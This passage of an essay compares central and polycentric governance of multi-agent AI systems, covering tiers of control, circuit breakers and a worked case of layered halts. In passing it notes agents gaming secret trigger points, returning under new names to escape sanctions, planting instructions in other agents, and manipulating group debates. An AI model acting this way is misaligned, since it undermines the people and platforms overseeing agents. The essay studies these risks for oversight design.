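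*When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) compares agents to a hundred fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten return with a full catch. Fewer boats may turn back next time, however well-meaning their captains are. Bariach and Law conclude that well-aligned agents do not necessarily form an aligned group, and they recall Hobbes's case for a sovereign. The fishers of Alanya kept order without a sovereign, but they knew one another and met again every morning, whereas an agent can return under a new name.

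Two of Ostrom's principles would be risky if "users" meant agents. The third would let agents change the limits that bind them. The seventh would require outside authorities to respect agents' right to govern themselves, so a regulator that halted a group of agents would be violating it.

Harré rewrites both principles for AI so that people affected by a system take part in decisions about it, and outside authorities respect the autonomy of local bodies that govern AI. He also allows sanctions up to complete deactivation and gives people the power to override a system's decisions. Under these changes, agents can no longer claim self-rule, but their owners still can. A company could cite the seventh principle to keep a profitable system running, so the right to self-government needs an exception for harm to outsiders.

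### Three tiers and a power held in reserve

Reid and colleagues, of Australia's Gradient Institute, avoid choosing one structure for every case. Who can stop an agent depends on which of their three tiers of shared governance it works in:

| Tier | Common rules | Why one party trusts another's agent | Who can stop an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organization governs every agent | It knows where each agent came from | That organization |
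| Federated | Several organizations accept one agreement and use shared infrastructure | The agreement or platform vouches for members | Each organization can stop its own, and the platform can shut out any of them |
| Open | Only standards that some participants adopt voluntarily | It can check the agent's credentials, or it has no reason to | Each organization can stop its own, and nobody can stop them all |

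An organization chooses its tier by deciding where to deploy, but it may also change tier without noticing. If a customer sends an agent to a company's service desk, a system the company thought it governed alone now includes an agent it doesn't control.

At the federated tier, Reid and colleagues want the shared framework to enforce limits on resource use, because a company whose agents hold back will get less than companies whose agents don't. They suggest circuit breakers, automatic controls that slow agents down as use rises, then restrict them, and finally pause the whole system. They would keep the trigger points secret so that agents can't game them. This conflicts with Ostrom's third principle, since members can't easily contest a rule they aren't allowed to see.

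Much of what the open tier needs doesn't exist yet. Technical standards for agent identities are ready, but no widely trusted body issues the identities. The closest model for one is Let's Encrypt, which made secure web connections nearly universal by giving websites free, automatic certificates. Operators also have no forum in which to agree to halt agents across several platforms, and it is unclear whether the law would protect an operator that triggered such a halt.

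Reid and colleagues call governance at this tier polycentric when independent authorities share a domain. Vincent Ostrom and his co-authors also require the centres to take account of one another. The ecosystem around OpenClaw, an open-source program for running one's own agents, would not meet that requirement. *Governance by Design*, by Anbang Ruan, checked it for 64 institutional functions and found at most 19% of them, and no coordination. One person's reading of public documents is rough evidence, but it suggests that several centres can exist without forming a system.

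The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* (2026) presents a programme that fits either side. It came out of a Paris workshop that the foundation held with the Brookings Institution, and it names five areas for action:

- Identify agents, with standard IDs and registries of models.
- Evaluate how agents behave when they meet other systems.
- Monitor them continuously, with automatic containment.
- Report incidents before they spread.
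- Create incentives through liability, insurance and purchasing standards.

Who should do each of these tasks is still under discussion, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *When AI Agents Meet*, an invitation to a follow-up seminar, lists it among its questions. Tech Policy Press' *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multiagent AI Interactions* discusses both registries and centralized incident reports and a possible decentralized infrastructure for cooperation between agents. Central authority suits some tasks better than others. An ID is most useful if every platform recognizes it, while testing how agents book hospital beds requires people who know hospitals.

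Financial markets already combine layers of control. In Harré's account, a trading firm limits its own programs, the exchange pauses trading when prices move too sharply, and a regulator oversees both. Some of these controls act in milliseconds, others daily, and firms revise their rules every few months. In a similar system for AI agents, the top layer could leave ordinary rules to the layers below and have only the power to halt them under conditions fixed beforehand.

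Speed is the main difficulty with this arrangement. Harré notes that AI agents can adapt in milliseconds, while people take days or weeks and institutional rules change over months or years. A halt that waits for a committee may come too late. Yet Almeida and colleagues warn against adding automatic controllers until people have no role left. One compromise is to let software start a pause but require people to approve any extension.

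### A violation that passes up the layers

Suppose sixty companies use agents to book delivery slots through one platform that can handle 10,000 requests an hour. Each company may send 100 an hour, so the normal load is at most 6,000. After an update to a popular model, one company's agents start sending 300 an hour. The company's own monitor detects this, stops the agents and restarts them with a hard limit, so nobody else needs to act.

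But 39 other companies run the same updated model, and their monitors miss the problem. Returning the first company to 100 requests an hour lowers the platform's hourly load only from 14,000 to 13,800, which is still far too high. Only the platform sees this total, because each of the other companies sees just a small fault of its own. The platform slows the offenders first and suspends them when the load doesn't fall. A hospital among them appeals, and the platform's panel restores its access at the normal limit.

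The suspended agents then look for slots on two rival platforms and overload those too. Each platform can shut agents out of its own service but can't stop them from moving on. All three platforms report the incident to the authority with the reserved power and identify the same model version. The authority may act only if a fault has spread beyond one platform and the platforms can't contain it. Both conditions hold, so it orders the firms that host the model to stop that version from making bookings for six hours while the developer repairs it. The order then lapses unless a panel of people renews it. The authority never decides whether 100 requests an hour is the right limit, because the platform and its members know more about that.

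The layers work in this example only because of preparations like those in the foundation's list. Without IDs that tie each agent to a company and a model version, the agents would look like unrelated customers to the three platforms. Joint testing might have caught the fault before the update went out, and liability for the damage would have given the 39 companies a reason to check their monitors. The layers are weakest against a company that runs the model on its own machines and ignores the order. According to Reid and colleagues, nobody can currently enforce a shutdown across the open internet.

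### Where the two sides part

The case for central safety control depends largely on how far a failure can spread. The 2010 Flash Crash, to which trading algorithms contributed, briefly wiped about $1 trillion off US share prices. It shows that programs can spread a disturbance quickly and that a market can recover from one. On Moltbook, researchers counted 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions that other agents would follow. A route for contagion therefore exists, but nobody knows how many agents obeyed. We can't learn about irreversible failures from experience in the same way, so the case for preventing them centrally will always rest partly on models and judgement.

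The sides also disagree about how similar agents are. If most agents run on a few models, local bodies provide less protection than their number suggests. Reid and colleagues note that no deployer can observe how far agents in open environments depend on the same models. The experiments with language models can't settle the question because they mostly used copies of the same model. A registry that linked agents to models would answer it directly, so it would be a good first step for either side.

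Another dispute is whether local overseers would act against their own interests. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, where margins rose by about 36% in markets with two or three sellers after the sellers adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms had no channel for agreeing on prices, and none was a language model. This is good evidence for having an overseer who doesn't share in the profits. But a competition authority for one market would meet that need, so the study doesn't show that a single body should oversee all agents.

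Deception by agents bears more on who should decide than on how many bodies should share authority. Ruan concedes that competing agents may treat institutions as obstacles to get around, and wants enforcement designed for that from the start. In one set of experiments that Reid and colleagues cite, adding a single persuasive adversary to a debate among agents lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. A council of agents that decides whether to halt other agents would be exposed to the same manipulation.

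The record of central authorities is mixed, as the failed government takeovers of forests showed, and an authority that often punishes the wrong party can be worse than none. Harré reports that trading firms with transparent oversight suffer fewer sudden crashes, but the passage he quotes in support is a proposal for stricter regulation, not a measurement. None of these examples involved a body whose only power was to halt activity. Such a body would need far less local knowledge than one that set catch limits or work schedules, but it would still have to recognize an emergency. A single false alarm could lead it to stop thousands of harmless agents at once, including some that hospitals rely on.
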